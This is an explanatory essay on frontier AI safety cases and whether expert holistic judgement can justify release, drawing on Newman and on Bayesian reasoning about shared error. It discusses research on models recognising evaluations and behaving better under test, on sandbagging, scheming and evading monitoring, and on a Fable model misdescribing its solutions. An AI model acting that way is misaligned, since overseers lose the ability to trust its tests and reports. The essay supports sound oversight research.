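# Whether expert holistic judgement can justify deploying a frontier AI model without a complete safety case

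## What is a safety case, and when is it incomplete?

A safety case is a written argument that uses evidence to show, step by step, why people can safely use a particular system for a particular purpose. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and offshore platforms, usually before a decision to build, license or operate something whose failure could kill people. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), an appraisal of how AI researchers have borrowed the method. In many industries, safety cases replaced an older approach that only required firms to show they had followed the design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s were evidence against that approach, because a firm could follow every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail.

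Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first general accounts of what a safety case would contain and who would read it. Nobody has yet written a complete one for a leading model, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Companies release models anyway, so their decisions rest partly on experts' overall judgement of a mixed body of evidence.

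### Models, releases and documents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model that was frontier last year may not be this year. Laws have begun to define the category, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions from California's frontier AI statute and the EU AI Act.

Deployment means making a model available for use. Internal deployment makes it available to the developer's own employees for practical work, restricted deployment opens it to selected outsiders, and general deployment opens it to the public. One model can pass through all three. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that the model's capabilities could be assessed, and launched it publicly on July 9, 2026. It also matters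 whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers or publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy published weights, so the developer cannot effectively take the model back.

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a company-wide policy for managing severe risks. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards during its development as well.

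A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the model's tests, safeguards and known problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers have adopted such documents unevenly and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues how much risk its models pose, though with a looser structure than a safety case.

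A safety case puts the burden of proof on its writer, because the reader starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. A system card lists the tests the developer ran, whereas the writer of a safety case must explain why those tests, with those results, are enough. The writer must do more than show that the company followed its own framework. If the framework permits the release of any model below a certain threshold, the writer must also justify the threshold.

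### How the argument works

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, evidence and arguments. The scope specifies the system and the conditions of use. The objectives define "safe enough". The evidence includes test results, expert opinion and records of process, and the arguments connect it to the objectives through a hierarchy of claims. An objective can be a number. In their example, the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year. An objective can also be a phrase such as "no unacceptable risk", which is less exact but may be more honest when nobody can calculate the number.

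Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose the phrase for that reason in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template is for an inability argument, in which a model is judged safe in some respect because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards. The danger here is that the model might give a novice serious help with a cyberattack. One branch of the argument runs as follows.

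| Level | Claim | What must hold for it to support the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk in this deployment | |
| Risk model | It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure | The chosen risk models include the easiest routes to serious harm |
| Proxy tasks | It cannot reach the apprentice's score on two sets of hacking puzzles | The puzzles and pass marks track ability in the real world |
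| Test result | It scored no higher than the apprentice baseline | The testers drew out the model's full ability |

A risk model here is a scenario in which a particular attacker uses a particular method to harm a particular target. There are far too many scenarios to test them all, so under the template, developers focus on those that are easiest to carry out, because an AI model that cannot help with an easy attack probably cannot help with a hard one.

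Evaluators can't test an attack on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark these by checking whether the solver found the string. Setting the pass mark takes more work, because to know what score would amount to serious help, evaluators need to know how novices and apprentices do on the same puzzles with only an internet search. Experiments can supply those baselines, though paid volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would.

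The argument uses two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as dividing cyber risk into a list of risk models. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, such as using a model's failure at puzzles as evidence that it would fail at attacks. Each step depends on a side-claim, shown in the right-hand column, that the list is long enough or that the puzzles resemble the attacks. In practice, most of the difficulty is in the side-claims. For example, it is easier to check a test score than to work out what it implies about attacks on the power grid.

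The example is for teaching and no longer describes the strongest models, at least in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Once a model has a dangerous capability, its developer has to argue something else, for example that safeguards will stop the harm (a control argument) or that the model will reliably behave well despite its abilities (a trustworthiness argument). Buhl and colleagues expected this shift and regarded it as the main long-run difficulty, because the methods for supporting the newer arguments were immature and developers would need them just when the stakes had risen.

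### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or the step leading to it. In the last row of the table, for example, the model might fail nearly all the puzzles when testers simply type in the problem and wait. An attacker might get better results by giving the same model a web browser and software for running code, letting it try many times, and training it further on worked solutions. The low score would still be an accurate test result, but it would no longer support the inference about the model's ability. Evaluators call this failure under-elicitation.

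A developer can do much to meet the objection. Goemans and colleagues describe evaluators who keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further effort brings little gain, check public leaderboards for tricks they have missed, and give the transcripts to independent reviewers. The developer can also set the maximum passing score low enough that a moderate jump in performance after release would not make the model dangerous. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they already included evaluations meant to elicit a model's full capabilities.

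None of this fully answers the objection. A state's hackers may have a private database of software flaws and train the model on it, which the evaluators cannot do. The model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging), which Goemans and colleagues treated in 2024 as hypothetical for the models of the time. Other defeaters challenge higher-level claims in the safety case. Under commercial pressure, evaluators may pick tasks that the model happens to do badly. Governments may know of attack methods that they keep secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete without anyone at the company being able to tell. A test can also have the wrong form. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

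So a complete safety case can still leave doubt. The writer has to name the serious objections and answer each well enough for the decision at hand. How much doubt remains is a separate question, which the template handles poorly because it treats every claim as simply true or false. The paper presenting the template acknowledges this weakness and suggests attaching probabilities to claims and combining them up through the structure. Claims that are each likely to be true can together give rather weak support to a conclusion that depends on all of them. If the top claim depends on ten independent sub-claims and the experts are 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 per cent. That does not mean there is a 40 per cent chance of disaster, since a model can be harmless even if one argument for its harmlessness fails.

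### Where a case can fall short

A safety case is incomplete when a needed claim is missing, a claim lacks support, or a known objection has no answer. A company's use of the case can also be defective, if the release goes beyond the conditions the case covers or nobody independent has examined it. Each of these defects can be a gap in the paperwork or a gap in knowledge, and the difference matters. Somebody can close a paperwork gap by writing down what the staff already know or by carrying out an existing procedure, but no amount of work on the document will close a knowledge gap. Ziosi and colleagues draw a similar distinction across AI risk management, between problems that reflect a lack of scientific consensus and problems where consensus exists but organisations have failed to act on it. Some gaps fall between the two types, because evaluators know how to run the tests but have not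 yet run them.

Missing claims can belong to either type. If the company's biologists have studied the risk of weapons and the writer left their work out, the writer can quickly add it. A claim that nobody thought of is harder to fix. Goemans and colleagues suspect that this is the core challenge for frontier AI, because the models are opaque and people can put them to almost any use, and they see no settled way to tell when a list of risk models is long enough. Their template covers only cyber risk. A full case would need similar branches for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for loss of control over the model, plus a claim that the combined risks remain acceptable.

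Unsupported assumptions are easier to find, since a careful writer marks them. The template assumes, without evidence, that the only important sources of under-elicitation are lack of effort by the testers and sandbagging by the model, which leaves a knowledge gap. Its assumption that every cyberattack is of either a known or a novel kind needs no evidence, because it is true by definition. A third sort of weakness is evidence that appears to support a claim but does not. For the claim about novel attacks, the template offers evidence that the developer will monitor for them, revise the case if they appear, and withdraw the model in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. Their objection has merit, and the writer can partly address it by spelling out the missing argument. But redrafting cannot settle whether monitoring would catch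 a new kind of attack before it did serious damage.

The template lists that last doubt as a defeater without an answer, along with the observation that a company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its own product. Goemans and colleagues deliberately left both open because they were publishing a template, not defending a release. In a real safety case, the doubt about the speed of novel attacks would mostly reflect a gap in knowledge. The company could at least partly fix its reluctance to act, for instance by giving someone outside the product team the authority to withdraw the model.

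A safety case can be incomplete because it covers a different release from the one the developer makes. This defect is the easiest to detect, though perhaps also the easiest to overlook. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that the public reaches through the developer's servers, with an AI assistant flagging suspicious use to staff. The case allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, after which the developer must write a new one. If the developer then publishes the weights, it loses this monitoring and the case no longer applies. Sometimes the developer only needs to update the document. More often, the wider release raises questions that nobody has investigated, and the developer can then limit the release to what the case covers.

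A safety case that has not been independently reviewed has a procedural gap. The missing review doesn't weaken the argument itself, but it makes the argument's strength harder to judge, because people who have worked for months towards a release are badly placed to think of reasons against it. A review may take some time and find nothing new, but if it finds an unlisted defeater, the case was less complete than its writers believed.

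### From writer to decision-maker

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues set out a three-party process for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The writer sends the case to a red team, whose job is to find flaws in it. The red team either returns it with objections or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also send it back. The red team may work for the company or for an outside body, and the decision-maker may be senior management, a board or a regulator. In nuclear power, a regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence.

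OpenAI's process partly follows this pattern. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal deployment, and from there to external deployment. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also says it has introduced safety cases.

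An ethics board is a more independent critic than the company's own safety team, but it has less time and less practical experience with the models. Other industries have learned that without a capable reviewer, the writers of a safety case can easily end up confirming what they already believed, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They have also learned to start the case early. Feakins and colleagues want developers to build the case alongside the system, from the beginning of development until the system is retired. They complain that AI researchers tend to wait until the end and then argue that a system is safe because testing found nothing wrong.

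The decision-maker in this scheme can approve the case or return it. Returning it makes sense if the writer only needs to fix the paperwork, but if the case needs knowledge that nobody has yet, returning it may amount to refusing the release until researchers obtain that knowledge. Buhl and colleagues accept that consequence for sufficiently advanced systems, which they think nobody should deploy until there can be reasonable confidence that the risk is acceptable, "that is, until it is possible to produce an adequate safety case". Those two conditions are not obviously the same. In a footnote, they concede that someone might in theory have good reasons for confidence that are hard to write down or communicate, but they find it hard to imagine a real example. Yet they also advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. Until then, decisions have to rest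 partly on something else, which in practice has been expert judgement.

The question is therefore whether a decision-maker may release a frontier model whose safety case has known gaps by relying on the judgement of experts who have weighed the evidence as a whole and still think the model safe enough. If so, the remaining questions are which gaps are acceptable, which users should have access and what checks should apply.

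## What is holistic judgement, and how can it support a conclusion?

Holistic judgement is an overall conclusion that an expert draws from many pieces of evidence without a stated rule for combining them. Suppose a company asks a security researcher whether a new model is safe enough to release. She reads the test results, the red team's notes and the logs from two months of internal use. She also knows which tests have misled people before, how the previous model behaved after release, and which of her colleagues tend to overstate their findings. After a week she concludes that the risk is acceptable. She can name the evidence that influenced her most and say roughly what would have changed her mind, but she has no formula that someone else could apply to the same evidence to reach the same answer.

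Holistic judgement is more than a hunch, which someone can have without reading the file and keep whatever the file contains. It also differs from a vote, which combines several people's conclusions under a stated rule, such as a simple majority, though each voter may have judged holistically. In a formal proof, anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion, and a stranger can check each step without trusting the author. A scoring rule for releases would add points for each test passed, deduct points for each serious incident, and allow release above a fixed total. Any two people who apply the rule correctly to the same file will get the same total, whereas two experts who weigh that file holistically can disagree without either being able to show the other a mistake.

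The case for letting experts judge this way is that evidence has peculiarities nobody foresaw when writing the formula. If staff find out the day before release that a test's answers had leaked into the training data, a sensible expert will ignore the result, but the formula will still count it. However, an expert with that freedom could also ignore a worrying result, so her confidence can't settle much by itself. The decision-maker needs warrant, meaning whatever makes it reasonable to act on the expert's conclusion. People can feel very confident with little warrant, or hesitate over a conclusion that the evidence amply supports.

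### Newman's converging probabilities

The English theologian John Henry Newman gave the classic account of this kind of reasoning in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870). He wanted to defend religious faith, but many of his examples come from history, law and everyday life. He argued against a rule he found in John Locke, that people should believe a thing only as firmly as the evidence for it allows. A philosopher whose lecture is in the Gifford Archives remarked that Newman attacked this rule vigorously even though it can easily seem a platitude.

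Newman thought the rule misdescribed how reasonable people believe. In *Chapter 8. Inference* of the book, available online at Newman Reader, he distinguishes inference from assent. Inferring a statement means accepting it on the condition that its premises hold, while assenting to it means accepting it outright. He then asks how conditional inference can lead to unconditional assent.

Newman argues in Newman Reader's *§ 2. Informal Inference* that people become certain about concrete questions by accumulating independent probabilities. Each is too weak to settle the matter, and together they are too many and too subtle to set out as steps in a formal argument. Newman's English readers were sure that Great Britain is an island, though few of them had sailed round it or met anyone who had. They had seen maps, had never heard anyone deny it, and knew countless facts of history and trade that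 would make no sense if the country were joined to France. None of this is a formal proof, but Newman thought they were right to be certain.

Newman borrowed an image from Newton's *Principia*. If someone keeps adding sides to a regular polygon inside a circle, the polygon comes as close to the circle as they like without ever becoming one. Evidence can approach proof in the same way, and an experienced person can see which conclusion it is approaching without complete proof. Jurors reason like this when they convict on circumstantial evidence. In a murder trial he describes, the prosecution's story passed from witness to witness. The judge told the jurors that they needed the degree of certainty on which they would settle the most important business of their own lives, not the certainty of having watched the killing.

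Newman insists that the jurors still had to be certain that the prisoner was guilty, not just that a guilty verdict was expedient. Similarly, experts who advise a company to release its model because a competitor is about to release a worse one may be giving good advice, but they have not judged the model safe.

In Newman Reader's *Chapter 9. The Illative Sense*, Newman calls this power of judging the "illative sense" when a person has it to a high degree. "Illative" means roughly "inferring", and he uses "sense" as in "good sense", not "sixth sense". A reasoner should still use explicit argument as far as it will take her, but she needs judgement to choose her starting assumptions, decide which objections deserve consideration, and determine when the evidence is enough. Newman thinks no set of rules can replace her judgement in these decisions.

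Newman's model for the illative sense was Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a particular situation requires when general rules are too vague to help. Aristotle compared equity, which adjusts a law to a particular case, to the lead rule that masons on the island of Lesbos bent to fit uneven stones. Practical wisdom comes from practice, so it tends to be limited to what a person has practised. Newman makes the same point about the illative sense, which someone may have in history but lack in philosophy. Two people who each reason well in their own field may both fail on a question that belongs to a third. Whether to release a frontier model looks very much like such a question, because it draws on computer security, biology, the behaviour of trained networks and the habits of the company's own managers, and nobody has long practice in all of them.

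The philosopher Michael Polanyi later supplied the term that most people now use, tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. Newman had made the same observation about telling two brothers apart. A tester who has read thousands of transcripts may sense that a model's refusals are brittle before she can explain why. Buhl and colleagues doubted that there were real examples of good reasons that are hard to write down. Newman and Polanyi offer many, though none concerns anything as new as a frontier model. In practice, experts could write down much of what they leave unsaid if they had time. Even when the tester can't explain her judgement, she can often predict which prompts will break the refusals, and someone else can try them.

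Newman repeats a story about a judge who advised a friend, newly appointed to important duties, to lay down the law boldly and never give reasons, because his decisions would probably be right but his reasons would certainly be unsatisfactory. This advice may suit someone with long experience of similar cases, but it suits a company much less well when outsiders have to decide whether to believe it. Newman grants that the illative sense supplies "no common measure between mind and mind". Stated arguments do supply a common measure, which is a good reason to write them down even if something else convinced the expert.

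### Why feeling certain is not enough

The main objection to Newman is that he explains the psychology of how people become certain without showing that they should. He comes close to admitting this when he writes that how people can be certain is not his business and that "for me it is sufficient that certitude is felt".

His own examples show why it isn't sufficient. He mentions that people long believed that the sun went round the earth, and their grounds were much like his readers' grounds for thinking that they lived on an island. Everyone said so, and nothing in their experience contradicted it. He also describes a quarrel among historians of the ancient world. Barthold Niebuhr claimed that a trained historian could reconstruct early Rome from fragments by a kind of tact, and George Cornewall Lewis complained that this amounted to "an occult faculty of historical divination". George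 Grote, who also took part, was dismayed to find scholars holding opposite views about the origin of the Homeric poems with equal and absolute conviction, which meant that at least one side was certain and wrong. Newman sympathised with Niebuhr, and he traced such quarrels to the different assumptions scholars brought to the evidence. That may well be right, but it doesn't help an outsider choose between them.

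Newman has two replies. The first is that people can't check the human mind from outside it, so anyone who demands a proof that reasoning is reliable will have to use reasoning to assess the proof. This is true, but it shows only that people must trust judgement in general, not that they must trust a particular expert on a particular question. The second is that God gave human beings their faculties, so they may use them with confidence. A reader who doesn't share this belief needs some other ground, and even a believer might question whether that confidence should extend to predicting the behaviour of neural networks.

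A better reply is to keep Newman's description but justify relying on a person's holistic judgement by their track record. A harbour pilot who brings ships in through shifting sandbanks could not write down a complete rule for doing it. A shipowner doesn't need one, because the pilot has brought in hundreds of ships and very few have run aground. It is reasonable to rely on an inference that nobody has spelled out if the person's inferences of that kind have usually been right in conditions like the present ones. Newman supplied part of this reply when he said that the illative sense comes from training and is tied to a subject. He would have resisted the rest, since he held that it is a rule to itself and appeals to no judgement beyond its own. Accepting the reply means rejecting that claim, which seems worthwhile. Holistic judgement can then support a conclusion, but part of the support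 is a record of past results that other people can inspect. How good such records are is a question for research on expert accuracy.

Newman's unconditional assent is also more than a release decision requires. It suits a juror, who has to choose between guilty and not guilty, and everyday beliefs to which nobody assigns a probability, such as that Great Britain is an island. But a decision-maker weighing a small chance of a very large harm needs to know how small the chance is. An expert may feel equally confident whether the chance that a model is unsafe is 0.4 per cent or 9 per cent, yet those figures could justify opposite decisions. Locke's rule is therefore the better guide for this purpose, and the part of Newman's account worth keeping is his claim about accumulation.

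### When many signs count as many

That claim has an exact counterpart in probability theory. Newman quotes the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who said that probable proofs "not only increase the evidence, but multiply it". In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, this is literally true:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

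The prior odds of a hypothesis are its odds before anyone looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose that experts start with even odds that a model is safe, and that they run five tests. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. One pass only raises the probability that the model is safe from 50 to 75 per cent. But five passes multiply the odds by 3 five times, to 243 to 1, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.4 per cent. Newman described this kind of reasoning, in which several signs prove little separately but together come near to proof.

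The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. Among unsafe models, passing one test must not make a model more likely to pass the next, and the same must hold among safe models. Passes on different tests will still be correlated across all models, because safe models tend to pass all of them.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an unsafe model is of a kind that recognises the tests, behaves well while they last, and so passes at the safe model's rate. The probability that an unsafe model passes all five becomes

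0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.061

where previously it was 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. A safe model passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Dividing 0.59 by 0.061 gives odds of about 9.6 to 1. The test results are exactly the same as before, and the chance that the model is unsafe has gone from 0.4 to 9.4 per cent.

| Tests passed | Odds that the model is safe, if the tests are independent | Odds with a 10% chance of recognition |
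|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | just under 10 to 1 |

However many tests the experts add, the odds that the model is safe never pass 10 to 1, so the probabilities converge, in Newman's terms, but not on proof. The first pass multiplies the odds by 2.5, the second by 2 and the fifth by only 1.07. Each pass makes it less likely that the model is an ordinary unsafe one, which would probably have failed by now, but does nothing to rule out an unsafe model that is situationally aware. After five passes, if the model is unsafe, there is a 96 per cent chance that it is situationally aware, so more tests of the same sort can add little.

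The ceiling on the odds is the prior odds divided by the chance of recognition. With even prior odds and a 1 per cent chance, it is 100 to 1, and five passes reach 71 to 1. To keep most of the original 243, the experts would have to put the chance at around one in a thousand. All these numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to find, because nobody has a stock of dangerous frontier models to test for how often they pass. Bayes' rule therefore can't replace the experts, but they can use it to find the assumption that matters most. Otherwise, a panel could easily spend a month refining the 0.9 and the 0.3 and never discuss the 10 per cent.

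The hard ceiling depends on the scheming model recognising either every test or none. If it instead spots each test 80 per cent of the time, and its misses are random, it passes each test with probability 0.78, and five passes give odds of 19 to 1. Twenty passes give about 175 to 1, so extra tests are useful again, though twenty fully independent tests would give odds in the billions. Adding tests that are hard to recognise helps much more than adding ones that are easy to recognise.

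Newman's definition of informal inference already requires independence, and he saw how that condition could fail. Perhaps everyone believes that Great Britain is an island, he says, "on the credit of each other". He also discusses Jean Hardouin, a Jesuit scholar who maintained that thirteenth-century monks had forged much of Latin literature, including the *Aeneid*. Newman concedes that modern readers depend on the monks, since every text reached them through medieval copyists, and even a thousand manuscripts would not be independent evidence if one workshop could have produced them all. He therefore asked whether the common source was capable of producing the evidence. Hardouin accepted some Latin works as genuine, and there was plenty of undisputed medieval writing to compare with them. Newman concluded from the comparison that the monks could not have written Virgil's poetry, though they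 could have copied it.

For AI tests, the corresponding question is whether an unsafe model could have passed a series of tests by recognising them as tests. A few years ago, an expert could have said no, much as Newman did about the monks.

### Whether models recognise tests

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurement of it in *EvalDetectBench*, a project of the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked each model, through up to five differently worded questions, whether the record came from a test. Their main measure is the probability that a model ranks a random record from a test as more test-like than a random record from real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and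 perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

Chinese models seem to be catching up with US models in evaluation awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported a research lab's finding that they had gone from almost none to nearly the US level within months.

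These scores measure whether a model can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when prompted is unlikely to do so unprompted. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have checked. A model could hide the ability by deliberately answering badly. Their examples of real use also come from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Still, the ability is clearly common and growing.

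Models often remark in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, but an expert who finds no such remark has only weak evidence that the model noticed nothing. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with published weights and found in all of them a pattern of internal activity that separated tests from ordinary conversations. When they ran the models on a test of honesty, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness in their wording, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers showed one. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the pattern might partly reflect differences of style between test questions and chat.

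A different problem arises when a model often says that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model said this so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results.

The odds calculation depends on how awareness of being tested affects behaviour, and the evidence on this is patchier. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, wrote in March 2026 that awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests on existing models. The best way to show such an effect is to change the awareness and see whether behaviour changes. According to an Anthropic system card passage reproduced in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the company suppressed one internal signal of being tested and saw moderately more misaligned behaviour.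 Other signals, and random ones used as a control, had much smaller effects. The model's good behaviour in the audit therefore seems to have depended partly on its treating the situation as a test, though even with the signal suppressed it behaved better than one earlier Claude model did normally.

The clearest illustration is also the least formal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt included an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. If resisting the temptation counts as a pass, the added line raised Fable 5.2's pass rate from 66 to 93 per cent. The worked example assumes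 a larger jump of the same kind.

peralice had also run Fable 5.2 through a whole set of such tempting tasks. It cheated almost never on nearly all of them, and for a while peralice thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem. Then a closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed some of its solutions. On a programming task with exploitable flaws, which nobody had built as a trap, it cheated as well. peralice's tentative conclusion was that the model exploits weak grading about as much as another recent Claude model does, and that what had really changed was its response to recognisable traps. If so, a long row of clean results had one explanation behind it, and two results of another kind were enough to upset it. The work took a couple of days, and telling a model that it is in a benchmark is not the same as the model working it out. It would be rash to rest a release decision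 on this experiment, but it shows how quickly an impressive accumulation can shrink.

Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming sessions. The models stated that they were under evaluation in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, against 5 to 23 per cent of real sessions, and did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test. The researchers attribute this to models guessing what the test is for, sometimes wrongly. Models succeeded in 61 per cent of runs in which they correctly inferred that the test was about warnings, but in only 23 per cent of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious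 instructions hidden in the task. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real sessions only approximately.

This finding is less reassuring for a release decision than it sounds. If the 10 per cent chance of recognition applied to safe models instead, and made them pass at the unsafe rate, five passes would still give odds of 219 to 1. An error that makes good models look bad delays the company and may keep a useful model off the market, but it only slightly weakens a pass as evidence of safety. Errors that let bad models pass weaken that evidence much more. Hsu and Arnesen's models did better when they guessed the purpose correctly, which suggests that a model skilled at guessing would do well for that reason.

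### What an expert has to know about shared error

An expert needs an estimate of how likely it is that a particular model would have passed even if it were unsafe. Developers publish figures that resemble this estimate but measure something else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where Anthropic reports that readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its automated audit transcripts. For Opus 5.5 the share was 36 per cent. The paper objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of the direction or size of the effect on those choices. The objection is fair, because readers need both to tell whether the 43 per cent should lower their confidence in the audit, and by how much.

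Recognition is only one source of shared error. Under-elicitation makes every capability score too low. If another AI model marks all the tests, its blind spots affect all the marks. Experts can share errors too. Five specialists who have all read the same summary from the safety team are like Newman's islanders believing on each other's credit, and their agreement adds little to one specialist's opinion. So before counting favourable signs, it helps to group them by what could make them all wrong together, with fifty tests that one cause could invalidate placed in a single group.

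A second group of evidence can add a lot. In the worked example, the odds stayed just below 10 to 1 no matter how many of the original tests were run. One further piece of evidence that recognition could not affect, with the same modest likelihood ratio of 3, would raise them from 9.6 to about 29 to 1. Such evidence might come from how the model behaves in work it has every reason to think is real, or from study of its internal activity.

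Anthropic appears to have drawn a similar lesson. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and says it plans to maintain parallel lines of argument. It also warns that models may understand how it monitors them better than researchers think. A model could use the same general awareness of its situation to recognise and pass tests and to avoid monitoring by finding its gaps. Two arguments in separate chapters of a risk report can therefore belong to one group, and the expert has to ask what would have to be true for both to fail.

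The expert also has to estimate, however roughly, the chance that a shared cause is at work in an unsafe model, because that chance limits how much evidence the whole group of tests can provide. Experiments could inform the estimate by telling the model that it is in a test, suppressing the internal signal, or comparing tests with matched real use, but so far they have given results only for particular models and behaviours. The abilities that Li and colleagues found are widespread, and at least some models change their conduct when they think they are in a test, so it's hard to see how an expert could defend a chance far below 1 per cent for a leading model on behavioural tests alone. If the chance is 1 per cent and the prior odds are even, no number of passes would raise the odds that the model is safe above 100 to 1. That might be enough for some releases. An expert who can't defend any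 figure should treat the tests as one favourable sign of unknown strength, and tell the decision-maker that she has done so.

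## Do safety cases do away with expert judgement?

A complete safety case still depends on expert judgement. Writing one breaks a large judgement into many smaller ones and makes experts write more of their judgement down. But someone still has to choose which risks to consider, decide whether a test represents the real danger, say how much risk is acceptable, and judge whether objections have been answered. Experts also still have to estimate how likely it is that their pieces of evidence share a hidden flaw.

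### Judgement inside a published case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. The case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these. If both claims hold, Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming. Readers can follow that logic without special expertise, but deciding whether to believe the claims requires it.

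*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by a team of six outsiders with experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. Then they checked its logic, made their own list of ways an internal model could do severe damage, looked for counter-examples, and wrote three counter-cases against its main supports. They deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to favour the conclusion that the system is safe. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published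 documents.

A safety case can leave unclear exactly which risks it is meant to cover. DeepMind's safety framework treats misuse, AI research and misalignment as separate categories, which leaves out a person and a scheming model working together, as well as harm from plain mistakes. Facts about the model don't settle whether the case should cover these. Feakins and colleagues raise the same problem with goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards a goal that doesn't quite match what they want. Safety engineers would call that a hazard, but AI researchers often restrict their cases to catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether the flaw becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. They want developers to begin with a systematic search for hazards, as other industries do. That would find many hazards, but someone would still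 have to decide when the list is long enough.

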